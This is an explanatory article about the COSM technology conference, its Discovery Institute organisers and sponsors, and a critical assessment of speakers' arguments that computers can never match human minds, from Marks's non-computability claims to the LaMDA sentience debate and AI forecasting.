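# The COSM technology summit and its skepticism about artificial superintelligence

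## The conference, its organisers and its AI sessions

COSM is an annual American technology conference that the Discovery Institute, a Seattle non-profit, has run since 2019. The writer and investor George Gilder, who co-founded the institute, designs the programme. The conference met in Bellevue, across Lake Washington from Seattle, until 2024, and has met in Scottsdale, Arizona, since 2025. Speakers cover chips, money, energy, biotechnology, China and artificial intelligence (AI). The organisers believe that computers will not equal the human mind, but they have repeatedly invited people who think the opposite.

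Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do about everything a human mind can do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in nearly every field. An argument that rules out AGI would ordinarily rule out superintelligence too, and most of the skepticism about superintelligence at COSM rests on such arguments. Alignment, a separate issue, is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. COSM's own literature uses these terms loosely. Its *About* page for 2026 lists "AGI" among the age's "singularities" without defining it.

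### Gilder, the Discovery Institute and the Bradley Center

Gilder became famous with *Wealth and Poverty* (1981), a defence of supply-side economics, and then turned to technology. The conference takes its name from *Microcosm*, Gilder's book on the microchip, and *Telecosm*, on broadband. *Life After Google* covers blockchain, the shared ledger behind cryptocurrencies, which Gilder expects to break up the power of the big internet companies. In the late 1990s Gilder began hosting a yearly Telecosm conference with *Forbes* magazine. COSM seems to count those meetings as part of the same series, since the programme for the second COSM, in 2021, lists a dinner talk by the chip designer Carver Mead called "Reflections on Twenty COSMs".

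The Discovery Institute is best known for promoting intelligent design, the claim that an intelligent cause explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. Scientific bodies reject the claim. In 2002, the board of the American Association for the Advancement of Science resolved that intelligent design lacked scientific warrant and had no place in science teaching. In December 2005, a federal judge in Pennsylvania, John E. Jones III, ruled in *Kitzmiller v. Dover Area School District* that intelligent design is not science, that it cannot be separated from its creationist origins, and that a public school board had violated the Constitution by bringing it into biology classes. The institute disputes the ruling, though it had opposed requiring schools to teach intelligent design. In its 2025 press release for COSM, the institute mentions none of this and describes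 its work as economics, education, science and technology, bioethics and AI.

The people involved in COSM and in the intelligent design movement overlap considerably. Stephen C. Meyer, who directs the institute's centre for intelligent design, sat on two COSM panels in 2021, one of them about AI and war. The mathematician William Dembski, a COSM regular, is among the movement's chief theorists. He and Robert J. Marks, an engineering professor at Baylor University, have argued in their writing on evolution as a search process that a blind search does no better than chance unless someone has built information into it. The claim that a computer cannot create anything its programmers did not put there is closely related. However, Judge Jones was ruling on biology lessons, and the argument about computers has to be assessed separately.

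Marks directs the institute's Walter Bradley Center for Natural and Artificial Intelligence, which publishes the news site Mind Matters. A standing appeal for donations on the site, printed for instance under *COSM 2023 Now on YouTube!* (2024), promises coverage of AI "in light of the enduring truth of human exceptionalism", meaning that human beings differ in kind from everything else, machines included. The centre therefore openly treats as true one of the claims that COSM's panels debate. It sponsored the main AI panel in 2019, according to Mind Matters' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Now Nearer or Impossible?*, and it posts the conference recordings. Most written accounts of what speakers said at COSM come from the host, through Mind Matters or the conference's own site.

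### Who attends, and who pays

COSM is aimed at business people more than academics. Its stated mission is to stimulate debate among "industry leaders", and an advertisement by Gilder (2022) promised ticket buyers the company of "hundreds of investors, researchers, technologists, and tech executives". The ticket prices fit that description. Tickets for the first edition cost $950 until early September, then $1,450, and $1,950 in the last two weeks, according to Mind Matters' *If AI dumbed us down, would we even know?* (2019). Afterwards the organisers sold access to fourteen recorded sessions for $499, but they have put recordings of later editions on YouTube for free. In 2025 admission covered most meals but not hotel rooms, which COSM's *Register* page offered at $234 a night.

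COSM names its sponsors but doesn't say what they gave. The programme in COSM's *2025 Speakers* lists the asset manager BlackRock and the technology trade group NetChoice as sponsors of a lunch each, Microsoft as sponsor of a fireside chat, and Smead Capital Management as sponsor of the keynote dinner. Cole Smead, who runs Smead Capital Management, also chairs the conference. NetChoice's president moderated the technology policy panel, and a Microsoft vice president spoke at the company's sponsored chat on whether AI was living up to its hype. The other sponsors are private donors and a family foundation.

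### Seven editions

COSM skipped 2020 because of the pandemic, so the 2025 meeting was the sixth. The last five columns show counts of AI sessions, based on the rule explained below the table.

| Year | Dates and place | Theme | AI sessions | Practical use | Hardware | Mind | Risk or policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 23–25 October, Westin, Bellevue | AI, Blockchain, Crypto, and Life After Google | at least 5 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
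| 2021 | Bellevue | Paradoxes of the New World of Technology | 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 2022 | 9–11 November, Hyatt, Bellevue | Recovering Superabundance | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 2023 | 1–3 November, Hyatt, Bellevue | No single title; publicity centred on AI as ruin or rescue | at least 8 | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| 2024 | 31 October–1 November, Bellevue | New American Century (first announced as "Topocosm") | 5 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
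| 2025 | 19–21 November, Hilton, Scottsdale | The Vibe Shift | 6 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2026 | 18–20 November, Westin Kierland, Scottsdale | Reality Check | 7 scheduled | 2 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

The institute said it moved COSM to Arizona because of the state's chip industry. Taiwan's TSMC is building factories near Phoenix, and Intel is expanding there. Steven Buri, the institute's president, said the organisers wanted a place that "reflects where growth, innovation, and technology are happening". The programme has become more local as a result. In 2025 former governor Doug Ducey moderated a panel on training Arizona's technology workers. COSM's *2026 Agenda* includes panels on the state as a centre of chip-making and on its water supply. It also lists the heads of Phoenix's economic development council and tourist board at the opening reception, which their organisations helped to pay for.

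COSM's announcements do not reliably show who spoke. The 2025 press release listed the Nobel physicist John Clauser as a speaker, but he does not appear in that year's full programme. The 2019 AI panel was announced as "Does AI Make Us Dumb?", with the former Microsoft executive Craig Mundie among its members, but took place without him under the title "AI's Role in Unlocking Human Potential".

### What the AI sessions are about

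The table includes a session if its title or subtitle names AI or an AI company, if it is about AI according to a published description, or if it addresses whether the human mind is a machine. It excludes welcomes, closing remarks, backstage interviews and talks that treat AI as one technology among several, such as the investor Cathie Wood's 2023 talk on five "innovation platforms". Each session is placed in one group based on its title or, if the title is unclear, on its speakers or reports of what they discussed. The figures for 2019 and 2023 are minimums because they come from lists of recordings and Mind Matters' reports, not full agendas. The 2026 figures are based on the agenda as of 10 November, eight days before the conference opened.

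The largest group of AI sessions, 16 of 35, is about practical uses of AI, and most of these could have appeared at any technology conference. Mind Matters' *Final Release of COSM 2023 Videos!* (2024) describes a panel in which Juan Lavista Ferres and Babak Parviz spoke about using AI to reduce infant mortality and assess disaster damage, and another panel on road accidents. Venture investors discussed how AI was affecting their own market. In 2024 Swami Sivasubramanian, an Amazon vice president, talked about AI and cloud computing. In 2025 Ari Emanuel, who heads the sports and entertainment company TKO, opened the meeting by discussing AI's effect on those businesses.

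COSM is distinctive for its twelve sessions on the nature of mind or the limits of computation. The conclusion is usually clear from the title. The 2021 programme lists a session by the writer Erik Larson called "The Myth of Artificial Intelligence", subtitled "Why Computers Can't Think the Way We Do". The 2024 programme lists "It's Just an Apparition: Unmasking AI Hype", and the 2026 programme lists "Non-Computable You". Other sessions are more open, such as the 2025 dinner debate on whether human beings are machines.

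Only four sessions fall under hardware, but the rule undercounts this category because talks on chips at COSM seldom mention AI by name, even when the chips are made for AI. For example, the founders of Cerebras, which builds processors the size of a dinner plate for training AI models, spoke in 2021 under the heading "The New IC". Gilder's own talks on what will replace chips and data centres are undercounted for the same reason. Mead's twelve-minute talk in 2019, "Whence AI?", fits no category.

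That leaves two sessions in seven editions on risk or policy, one on AI in warfare (2021) and one on AI and intellectual property (2026). A broader count could add three more, which would make five of 37, still a small share. "AI: Friend or Foe?" (2022) sounds like a session on risk, but its best-known guest was Blake Lemoine, fired by Google after sharing conversations with a chatbot and declaring it sentient, so it is counted under mind. The 2025 policy panel included Neil Chilson, head of AI policy at the Abundance Institute, though its title mentions only "technology". That same year Eric Schmidt, formerly Google's chief executive, joined by video to discuss *Genesis*, a book on AI that Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Mundie.

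No session title or description at any edition of COSM mentions alignment. The closest is a 2024 panel called "Will We Be Haunted by a Non-Hallucinatory AI?", since hallucination, in which a model presents falsehoods as fact, is one way a system can fail its users. The two speakers were a company founder and a former OpenAI prompt engineer, and the listing does not present the panel as safety research. Speakers may have raised alignment in sessions on other topics.

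The organisers knew that some people consider AI dangerous. Mind Matters' *Register Now for COSM 2023* (2023) opened with the disagreement between two pioneers of the field, Geoffrey Hinton, who sees AI as a dire threat, and Yann LeCun, who sees an opportunity. It promised that COSM would "transcend these limited visions" by looking to economics, materials science and physics. None of the eight known AI sessions from that year was about the threat.

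AI's share of the programme has grown. The 2022 meeting, which ended less than three weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, had one AI session out of about sixteen. The 2023 meeting had at least eight. For 2026 the organisers scheduled seven out of about sixteen.

### Who speaks on AI

Marks is on the programme of every edition and in six of the twelve sessions about the mind. Dembski spoke at the first five editions, though until 2023 he spoke about money and blockchain rather than AI. George Montañez, a computer scientist at Harvey Mudd College, joined the AI panels of 2019, 2022 and 2023. Jay Richards, a philosopher and senior fellow of the institute, conducted the backstage interviews for years and has recently moved to the stage. He moderated the 2025 debate on consciousness and has three roles in the 2026 programme.

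The most prominent speaker on the other side is Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and Google researcher, who spoke in 2019 and 2023. Kurzweil expects human-level AI by 2029 and, in about 2045, a merger of human and machine intelligence that he calls the Singularity. The panel that followed his 2019 talk was unconvinced. According to Mind Matters' *Tech Pioneer Ray Kurzweil We Will Merge with Computers by 2045*, its members seemed to think there were limits to what calculating machines can do. One of them was Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI, a research laboratory in Seattle. Etzioni, who had no tie to intelligent design, doubted that the pattern recognition of the day amounted to intelligence.

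Speakers from industry mostly discuss products and costs. Amazon and Microsoft have each sent several. Andrew Mayne, the former prompt engineer, spoke in 2024 and 2025 and was due back in 2026, along with Joshua Achiam, until recently OpenAI's chief futurist. Their reports can be awkward for the host. According to Gilder's write-up for COSM, Mundie told the 2019 audience that Google DeepMind software had worked out the correct shape of about 33 out of 40 proteins, while people unaided managed two or three. The write-up credits the result to the Go-playing program AlphaGo, but the protein program was AlphaFold. Gilder took the result as proof that computers can explore any "deterministic regime" at great speed, but immediately added that human minds are not deterministic.

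The amount of real debate varies by panel. Everyone on the 2024 session about AI hype, including the moderator, was a fellow, director or board member of the Discovery Institute, and all four participants in the 2026 session "Non-Computable You" hold posts there. At the 2025 dinner, however, Marks and the neurosurgeon Michael Egnor shared the stage with Michael Shermer, who directs the Skeptics Society and has criticised intelligent design for decades. For the last morning of the 2026 meeting, COSM scheduled Richards opposite Gaurav Suri, a neuroscientist and co-author of *The Emergent Mind*, which argues that intelligence arises from networks of simple units in both people and machines.

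## The argument that human minds do what no computer can

Behind much of the skepticism at COSM is an argument that Robert Marks has set out at book length. Marks (2022), in *Non-Computable You*, concluded that AI will never replace attorneys, physicians or design engineers, and that superintelligence is out of reach. The reasoning has four steps:

1. Computers can only run algorithms, meaning step-by-step procedures.
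2. Some things are not computable: no algorithm can produce them.
3. Human understanding, creativity and consciousness are among those things.
4. Therefore no computer will ever have them.

Marks gave a short version of the argument at the first COSM in 2019, on the panel that followed Ray Kurzweil's talk. According to Mind Matters, he said that non-algorithmic things "cannot be uploaded". He predicted that people would remember the Singularity as they remember the homunculus, the miniature human that alchemists hoped to make. The book repeats the comparison and treats artificial general intelligence as the homunculus of our time. The comparison is a forecast and provides no evidence for itself. Alchemists also failed to turn lead into gold, but physicists have since done it in minute amounts with particle accelerators.

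Few computer scientists would dispute the first premise. In 1936 the English mathematician Alan Turing described an imaginary machine that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a table of rules. Nearly everyone in the field accepts the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that this machine can compute anything that any step-by-step procedure can, given enough time and tape. Marks correctly infers that today's AI cannot compute anything that Turing's machine cannot. The second premise is a theorem, and the argument's problems begin with the third.

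### The halting problem

Some programs finish and others run for ever. The halting problem is to write one program that can examine any program, with any input, and always give the right answer about which will happen. Turing's work of 1936 showed that no such program can exist. A short proof goes like this:

1. Suppose that someone has written the program. Call it H. Given a program P and an input, H always stops and correctly answers "halts" or "runs for ever".
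2. Use H to build another program, D. Given any program P, D first asks H what P does when its input is P's own code. If H answers "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H answers "runs for ever", D stops.
3. Now run D on its own code. If H answers that D halts, D loops. If H answers that D loops, D halts.
4. Either way H is wrong, which contradicts step 1. So H cannot exist.

Marks uses Goldbach's conjecture, that every even number above two is the sum of two primes, to show what H could do if it existed. A programmer can easily write a program that tests the even numbers in turn and stops at the first exception. H could examine that program and determine, without running it, whether it would ever stop, which would settle the conjecture.

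The theorem rules out a program that is right about every case, but not programs that are right about a great many, and software engineers use such programs. It also does not show that computers are unable to settle Goldbach's conjecture. If a proof exists, a machine could find it, as a mathematician could.

### From "no program can" to "people can"

Turing's theorem also establishes nothing about people, so for his third premise Marks needs something that people do and no program could. Mind Matters' *Computer Prof* (2022) quotes a 2019 talk in which he goes straight from the halting problem to whether humans do anything non-computable. "And the answer, I would say, is yes," he says, and he offers creativity as the most testable case. In an interview that Mind Matters (2022) transcribed, Marks makes the same move and calls love, empathy and compassion "the obvious ones".

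Nobody has proved that any of these is non-computable. The tasks that mathematicians have proved non-computable are ones that people cannot do either. For example, no one can tell infallibly whether an arbitrary program will halt. Marks's other mathematical examples are finding the shortest program that will do a given job and mathematician Gregory Chaitin's number, which is the probability that a randomly chosen program halts. Marks calls both "unknowable" and reports that Chaitin, when asked, agreed that "non-computable" and "unknowable" mean the same thing. If they do, a task being non-computable is hardly a sign that people can do it.

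The meaning of "non-computable" also shifts during the argument. Turing's theorem applies the term to a function, a rule that assigns a correct answer to each input. Marks's everyday example is the taste of a lemon. He argues that you cannot convey it to a man born without taste or smell, so you cannot write it into software. But a taste is not the answer to a question, so the proof about H and D does not apply to it. Perhaps no computer will ever taste anything, but that needs a separate argument. Another of Marks's examples is the scientific method, which he says is not an algorithm because one of its steps is "form a hypothesis". That step is too vague to code as it stands, but it doesn't follow that no program can come up with hypotheses.

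William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the University at Buffalo, made a more general reply in *Will AI Succeed?* (2022). He argued that only a logical or mathematical argument could show some part of thinking to be non-computable, and that no such argument is as generally accepted as the halting proof. This leaves the third premise unproved but does not show that it is false.

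### The argument from Gödel

In 1961, the Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas made the best-known attempt to identify something human minds can do that no computer can. The physicist Roger Penrose developed Lucas's argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

The argument starts from a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The theorem applies to any set of axioms that is free of contradictions and rich enough for arithmetic, with mechanical rules for deriving proofs. Gödel showed how to construct a statement G that amounts to "these axioms do not prove G". If the axioms proved G, G would be false, and a contradiction would follow. So they don't prove G, and G is therefore true. Lucas pointed out that a computer generating theorems is such a system. He argued that we can see that its G is true, while the computer can never prove it, so our minds are not that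 computer or any other.

Hilary Putnam had already spotted the argument's main weakness in 1960. We can see that if the axioms are consistent, then G is true, but a computer can prove that conditional too. To conclude that G is true, a person would have to know that the axioms are consistent, and nobody is likely to know this about a program complicated enough to do everything a mathematician does.

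People are not consistent either. Mathematicians make mistakes and correct them, and Gödel's theorem sets no limit on a machine that does the same. Turing made this point in a 1947 lecture, saying that a machine expected to be infallible cannot also be intelligent. The philosopher C. H. Whiteley gave a third reply with a humorous example, the sentence "Lucas cannot consistently assert this sentence." Everyone except Lucas can consistently assert it, but this evidently doesn't make Lucas less of a thinker than anyone else.

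Penrose answered the critics at length, but most logicians remain unpersuaded. Even if he is right, his conclusion would not fully support Marks's. Penrose thinks that the brain uses some undiscovered, non-computable physics, and a machine built to use the same physics might think as we do. Marks acknowledges this possibility, calling quantum effects the materialist's "one dim star of hope".

### Gilder and Turing's "oracle"

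George Gilder cited Turing in support of this argument in the 2019 write-up for COSM. He wrote that, as Turing explained, all such programs "ultimately require human 'oracles' to program and interpret them".

Turing's own oracle, introduced in his doctoral thesis and published in 1939 in "Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals", was an imagined source that would give an ordinary machine the answers to a class of problems no machine can solve. He did not describe how it worked, except to say that it "cannot be a machine". It is not a person either, and it does not program or interpret anything. The idea let Turing compare degrees of unsolvability, because a machine with an oracle has its own halting problem, which it cannot solve.

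Gilder could find some support elsewhere in the thesis, where Turing discusses the "intuition" by which mathematicians recognise truths they have not formally derived. But Turing did not say that intuition was an oracle, and by 1950 he was arguing that machines might think. He answered the argument from Gödel then by saying that nobody had proved the human intellect free of the same limits. Gilder is right that people write programs and interpret the results, but this is unrelated to Turing's oracle.

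### Creativity and the Lovelace test

Marks considers creativity the most testable of the supposedly non-computable traits. The test is named after Ada Lovelace, who wrote in the 1840s that Charles Babbage's planned computing engine had "no pretensions whatever to originate anything". The cognitive scientist Selmer Bringsjord, with Paul Bello and David Ferrucci, defined the test in 2001. A program passes if it produces something through a repeatable process, not a hardware fluke, and its designers cannot explain how it did so, even with full knowledge of the program and time to study it.

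Marks gives a shorter version of this definition but then applies a looser one, writing that "anything outside of what the code was programmed to do" would pass. This changes the test from what the designers can explain to what they intended.

Two of the book's examples show how Marks uses the looser version. In 2016 the program AlphaGo, playing the champion Lee Sedol, made a move that astonished experts. Marks denies that this was creative, because AlphaGo was playing Go, as its makers had trained it to do. In his view, it would have passed if it had gone on to beat all challengers at Parcheesi. The other example comes from Marks's work for the US Office of Naval Research. He and a colleague had a computer search for rules that would keep a swarm of simulated prey alive as long as possible. The winning strategy was for one animal at a time to lead the predators in circles while the rest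 huddled in a corner. Nobody had expected this, but Marks doesn't count it as creative because the programmers had chosen the set of strategies for the computer to search.

One test of this argument is a mathematical discovery that OpenAI announced on 20 May 2026. An unreleased model had found a counterexample to a conjecture by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In 1946 Erdős asked how many pairs of points can be exactly one unit apart when you place a given number of points on a flat surface. He conjectured that the number of pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Quanta Magazine (2026) describes the counterexample as the first historically significant proof to come from an AI model, and as innovative because it used ideas from a distant part of mathematics. Human mathematicians improved on the result within weeks.

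Whether the model's proof counts as creative under the strict definition depends on what counts as an explanation. OpenAI's engineers know how they trained the model, and mathematicians can follow the proof, but nobody can trace through the network's billions of numbers why it produced that idea rather than another. If a general account of the training is enough, no trained network could pass, but if a full trace is required, networks pass all the time, even when their output is poor. The strict test seems to measure how well engineers understand their systems, so passing it is not good evidence of creativity.

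Marks's looser definition has a different problem. OpenAI presumably wanted a model that could solve mathematical problems, so in one sense the model did what its makers intended. But they did not give it a list of candidate solutions, as Marks and his colleague did for the swarm. The space of possible proofs is too large for blind search, and The Algorithmic Bridge's *The Month AI Conquered Math* quotes a judgement that another AI counterexample, from Anthropic's model Fable, was "highly unlikely" to have come from brute force. It is also hard to credit the user with the solution. Nature (2026) reports that Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics, used ChatGPT to solve another Erdős problem, number 1196, by a strategy that surprised specialists.

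The book says AI cannot reproduce the flashes of genius it attributes to humans "without first being given the answers in a batch of solutions". The unit distance result is a direct counterexample. A defender of Marks could say that these models learned from human mathematics and recombined it, which is probably a fair description of much of what they do. But the book's examples of human genius include Gauss and Penrose, who had also read other people's mathematics.

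Marks does not appear to have answered the mathematical results in print. In January, before the results described here, a lecture summary on the website of the engineering society IEEE SMC (2026) repeated that AI will never possess "emotions, creativity, or understanding". COSM scheduled a session with Marks for 19 November 2026 on whether human creativity is irreplaceable, but no account of it seems to have appeared by early December. He could reply with a view that Mind Matters attributes to him, that a concept is by definition no longer creative once someone has reduced it to a formula that a computer can use. No machine result could refute that view, but this also means it can't be used to predict what machines will be unable to do.

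### Understanding and the Chinese room

Marks's argument about understanding relies on a thought experiment that the philosopher John Searle published in 1980. Searle imagines himself in a room with an English rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He follows the rules to produce answers that a native speaker could have written, yet he understands no Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program is in the same position, and that running a program therefore cannot be enough for understanding.

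Marks used the example at COSM, on a panel summarised in Mind Matters' *The Limits and Possibilities of Artificial Intelligence*. In the slightly different version in his book, the room holds filing cabinets of cards, each with a question and its answer, and he calls IBM's quiz program Watson "simply a humongous Chinese room". This version makes the lack of understanding more obvious, but it is further from how current AI works. A language model can answer questions nobody has asked before, so it can't just be looking up cards.

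The usual objection is that although Searle doesn't understand Chinese, the whole system of man, rules and paper might. Searle replied that he could memorise the rules, leave the room and do everything in his head, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. Critics answer that there would then be a second process in his head that does understand Chinese, whether or not he is aware of the process. Philosophers have argued about this for more than forty years without settling it.

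Searle's Chinese room is of limited use to COSM's skeptics. Searle stipulated that the room's answers are as good as a native speaker's, so the example cannot show that a machine without understanding would perform badly. He also believed that brains cause minds and that the brain is a kind of machine. He argued that running the right program isn't enough to produce a mind, but he didn't argue that minds require an immaterial soul.

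### Was LaMDA sentient?

COSM's 2022 panel applied these ideas to Google's chatbot LaMDA. On 10 November Blake Lemoine, LaMDA's best-known defender, joined Marks and George Montañez on stage. Mind Matters' *Experts At COSM Debate Whether Chatbot Was Sentient* (2022) leans heavily towards the skeptics but reports some of Lemoine's case.

Marks began with the Turing test, which a machine passes if people can't tell its conversation from a human's. In his view, the test relies on surface appearances. He showed four photographs of real people beside four computer-generated faces. The two sets were hard to tell apart, but only the photographs showed people who had once been children.

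Montañez recommended asking "adversarial questions", which a system's makers have not prepared it for and which tend to produce nonsense. His best point was that people make excuses for the nonsense. Lemoine had described LaMDA as a sweet child of seven or eight. Montañez recalled an earlier chatbot whose makers had presented it as an immigrant teenager so that judges would blame its mistakes on poor English or goofing off. If people attribute every failure to immaturity, no conversation can be evidence against the claim.

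Lemoine said he was not trying to convince anyone, and expected people to find the matter obvious once they had more experience of such systems. His best point was that nobody programs these chatbots to say particular things. They learn from data, which he compared to the experiences of a human life, in a network he compared to the human brain. This answers the article's suggestion that LaMDA's remarks were "easily programmable" well. But the comparison with the brain is much looser than he made it sound, and learning from human writing weakens his evidence, because a system trained on that writing will produce talk about feelings whether or not it has any. LaMDA's output included a claim that it enjoyed spending time with friends and family, though it had neither.

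The adversarial questions are also limited because they test reasoning, and a creature can reason badly and still feel. As chatbots make fewer silly mistakes, Montañez's method will turn up fewer errors, but we will be no closer to knowing whether chatbots feel anything.

### The dissent over souls

By 2025 the argument had moved from computers to the soul, the subject of the dinner debate between Michael Egnor and Michael Shermer.

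Egnor argued that reason and free will "come through the brain, but not from it". According to Mind Matters' *Are Human Beings Machines?* (2025), he described a girl who was fully conscious though born without most of her brain. He said that epileptic seizures can trigger movements, sensations, memories and emotions but never reasoning, and that split-brain surgery does not appear to split abstract thought. He also cited near-death experiences.

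Shermer replied that people are biological machines produced by evolution, and that consciousness stops when the brain does. He mainly objected that a soul explains nothing unless someone can describe how it works. Mind Matters' *Skeptic Michael Shermer's (Non)-Vision of the Soul* (2025) records him asking how an immaterial soul could register light or respond to drugs, and why anyone would need a brain if a soul could reason without one. He put the probability of Egnor's view at 1 per cent, and allowed that good arguments might raise it to 10 per cent. Egnor answered that asking where reason comes from already assumes it has a location. Gilder, invited to join in, called materialism "a superstition".

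Shermer's last question was a good one, and Egnor's answer about location doesn't address it. The evidence from seizures is also weaker than it looks. A seizure is a disorderly burst of activity, and if reasoning depends on many parts of the brain working together, we would not expect a seizure to produce reasoning. Anaesthetics and brain injuries, however, stop or damage reasoning. That is consistent with Egnor's phrase "through the brain", but it is also consistent with Shermer's view, which doesn't require a soul.

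Neither position settles whether a computer could do what a human mind does. A biological machine might still do things that a digital computer cannot, so Shermer could be right about people and Marks about computers. An immaterial mind might produce only behaviour that a computer could match. According to COSM, Gaurav Suri and Jay Richards were due to discuss the question on 20 November 2026. There seems to be no published record of what they said, or of what was said in Marks's session the day before.

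### Consciousness and performance

Marks's four-step argument conflates the conclusion that machines will never be conscious with the conclusion that they will never outperform people. The lemon, the Chinese room and Egnor's patients all bear on whether machines can be conscious, which remains an open question, but superintelligence depends on how well machines perform.

Marks himself describes machines that get results without any inner life. On his account, AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol without understanding anything. He allows that AI may someday simulate common sense, and insists only that it won't understand what it is doing. But a simulation of good judgement that was right as often as the best experts would do an expert's job. His argument rules out superintelligence only if something non-computable in human thought affects the quality of the work. Marks sees this, which is why creativity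 matters so much to him. "Creativity is by definition non-algorithmic", he writes, "so AI superintelligence is unachievable". But if a machine can produce original mathematics without whatever Marks means by creativity, his conclusion about superintelligence does not follow, even if creativity is non-algorithmic.

In some jobs, a worker's inner life is part of what people want. On the 2019 panel, according to Mind Matters, Oren Etzioni asked whether patients with a serious illness would want to hear the diagnosis from a machine. Many would not, and the machine's lack of feeling would be a good reason to prefer a person, but not to doubt the diagnosis.

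## The argument that machine learning will stop short of human intelligence

Ray Kurzweil gave COSM audiences dated forecasts of what machines will be able to do. According to Mind Matters News' *Tech pioneer Ray Kurzweil*, he told the 2019 audience by video that computers would have common sense and pass the Turing test by 2029. He predicted that in the 2030s people would connect the outer layer of their brains to computers in the cloud, on the way to the merger of humans and computers he expects by 2045. He spoke again in 2023, and Mind Matters quotes him as saying that AI was "exactly where it should be right now" to reach human level by 2029, when it would "soar past us in every way".

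Several other COSM speakers thought machine learning would fall short of human intelligence, for reasons that don't involve souls or non-computable functions. In machine learning, the method behind nearly all current AI, a program adjusts itself to fit a large set of examples instead of following rules written by hand. These speakers' objections are easier to check than Marks's because they imply that machines will keep failing at particular tasks.

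### Forecasting from exponential growth

Kurzweil extrapolates from quantities that double at regular intervals. Oren Etzioni warned the 2019 audience that "if we extrapolate exponentials, we can be exponentially wrong". For example, suppose a forecaster expects some measure of computing to double every year, and so to grow 1,024-fold in ten years. If it actually doubles every two years, it will grow only 32-fold, and the forecast will be 32 times too high. After twenty years, the forecast will be 1,024 times too high. Growth can also level off, and the early part of a levelling curve is hard to distinguish from a true exponential.

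Forecasts can be too low for the same reason. Etzioni asked what the program that taught itself chess in four hours had "done for us lately", and Mind Matters News' *Is Ray Kurzweil's Singularity Nearer or Still Impossible?* added that AI achievements are generally one-offs, since a chess program does not go on to make progress against cancer. This fairly described the game-playing programs of the time, but not today's language models, because a single model can now write software, prove theorems and answer medical questions.

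The conference's host was still confident in October 2025, when Mind Matters News' *COSM 2025 Talk* (2025) declared that Kurzweil's merger with machines was "just not happening". Kurzweil had predicted the merger for 2045, so its absence in 2025 was not evidence against him. The article also quoted Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, who said that AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves) "just don't work" and would need about a decade of improvement. In September 2026, Live Science reported that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow, in 88 hours. Karpathy's claim that agents "just don't work" was soon out of date, although they may still lack other abilities he wanted, such as remembering what a user tells them.

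METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It judged that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research. In a separate analysis of OpenAI's figures, METR calculated that the models' error in predicting text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. The usual formulas relating a model's error to its size and training data would have suggested a slowdown.

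Neither figure measures general intelligence. Well-specified tasks leave out much of what makes jobs hard, such as working out what a client wants, and nobody knows how much ability a model gains from a given fall in prediction error. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check the first estimate.

Some well-informed people still expect a long wait. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel when AI would outperform 90th-percentile professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Assuming it happens this century, the median expert said 2050 and the median superforecaster, someone with an unusually good forecasting record, said 2047. The AI researcher Ege Erdil gave a median of 2040 for full automation in a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published in November. These milestones are more demanding than passing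 a Turing test, and the panel answered before most of the year's mathematical breakthroughs. Even so, Kurzweil's date for human-level AI is about two decades earlier than the panel's, and Etzioni's warning still applies to his date, though it is not a reason to think that progress will stop.

### Larson on induction and abduction

Erik Larson, who spoke at COSM in 2021, gave a reason for thinking that machine learning will stop short of human intelligence. In *Hyping AI Hinders Innovation* (Mind Matters News, 2021), an interview about his book *The Myth of Artificial Intelligence*, he distinguished three kinds of inference.

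- **Deduction** applies a rule to a case. All men are mortal and Socrates is a man, so Socrates is mortal.
- **Induction** gets a rule from cases. Every swan you have seen in England is white, so you conclude that all swans are white. One black swan in Australia proves you wrong.
- **Abduction** guesses at an explanation. You find the kitchen window broken and a cricket ball on the floor, and you conclude that children were playing outside.

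Larson argued that early AI researchers tried deduction, by writing rules, and that their successors switched to induction, by feeding programs huge amounts of data. Common sense and scientific discovery need abduction, and "nobody has a clue" how to program it. According to Mind Matters News' *Why Computers Will Likely Never Perform Abductive Inferences*, one difficulty is that the facts never settle which explanation is right. If a window is broken and a ball is on the floor, the ball may have broken the window, but a burglar might also have broken it and knocked the ball off a shelf.

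His conclusion was narrower than Marks's. He told the COSM audience that the quest for AGI was "doomed to failure" without a fundamental innovation, which leaves open the possibility that someone might find one. In the interview he said he had no strong views about the nature of the mind and was still working on AI.

Larson's main evidence at COSM was that computers could not work out what pronouns refer to. Mind Matters News' *Harvard U Press Computer Science Author Gives AI a Reality Check* (2021) gives the example of a speaker who tells an audience that computers are impressive but "they will never achieve artificial intelligence". We know at once that "they" means the computers. If the speaker says instead that "they will be sorry if they bought one of this year's models", "they" means the audience. But computers had largely stopped failing at such puzzles before Larson spoke. In *The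 Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (2022), Vid Kocijan and colleagues, including Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, reported that language models had passed 90 per cent on the standard test of this kind by 2019. The paper did not conclude that the models had common sense, but Larson could no longer use the puzzles to show that machines lacked it.

Larson also said that a system can't hold a conversation by having "ingested a million prior conversations", and that GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, might "every now and then" produce a paragraph that wasn't gibberish. ChatGPT, which came out about a year after his talk, could hold a conversation on almost any subject. It had learned largely by predicting the next word in existing text, which Larson considers induction.

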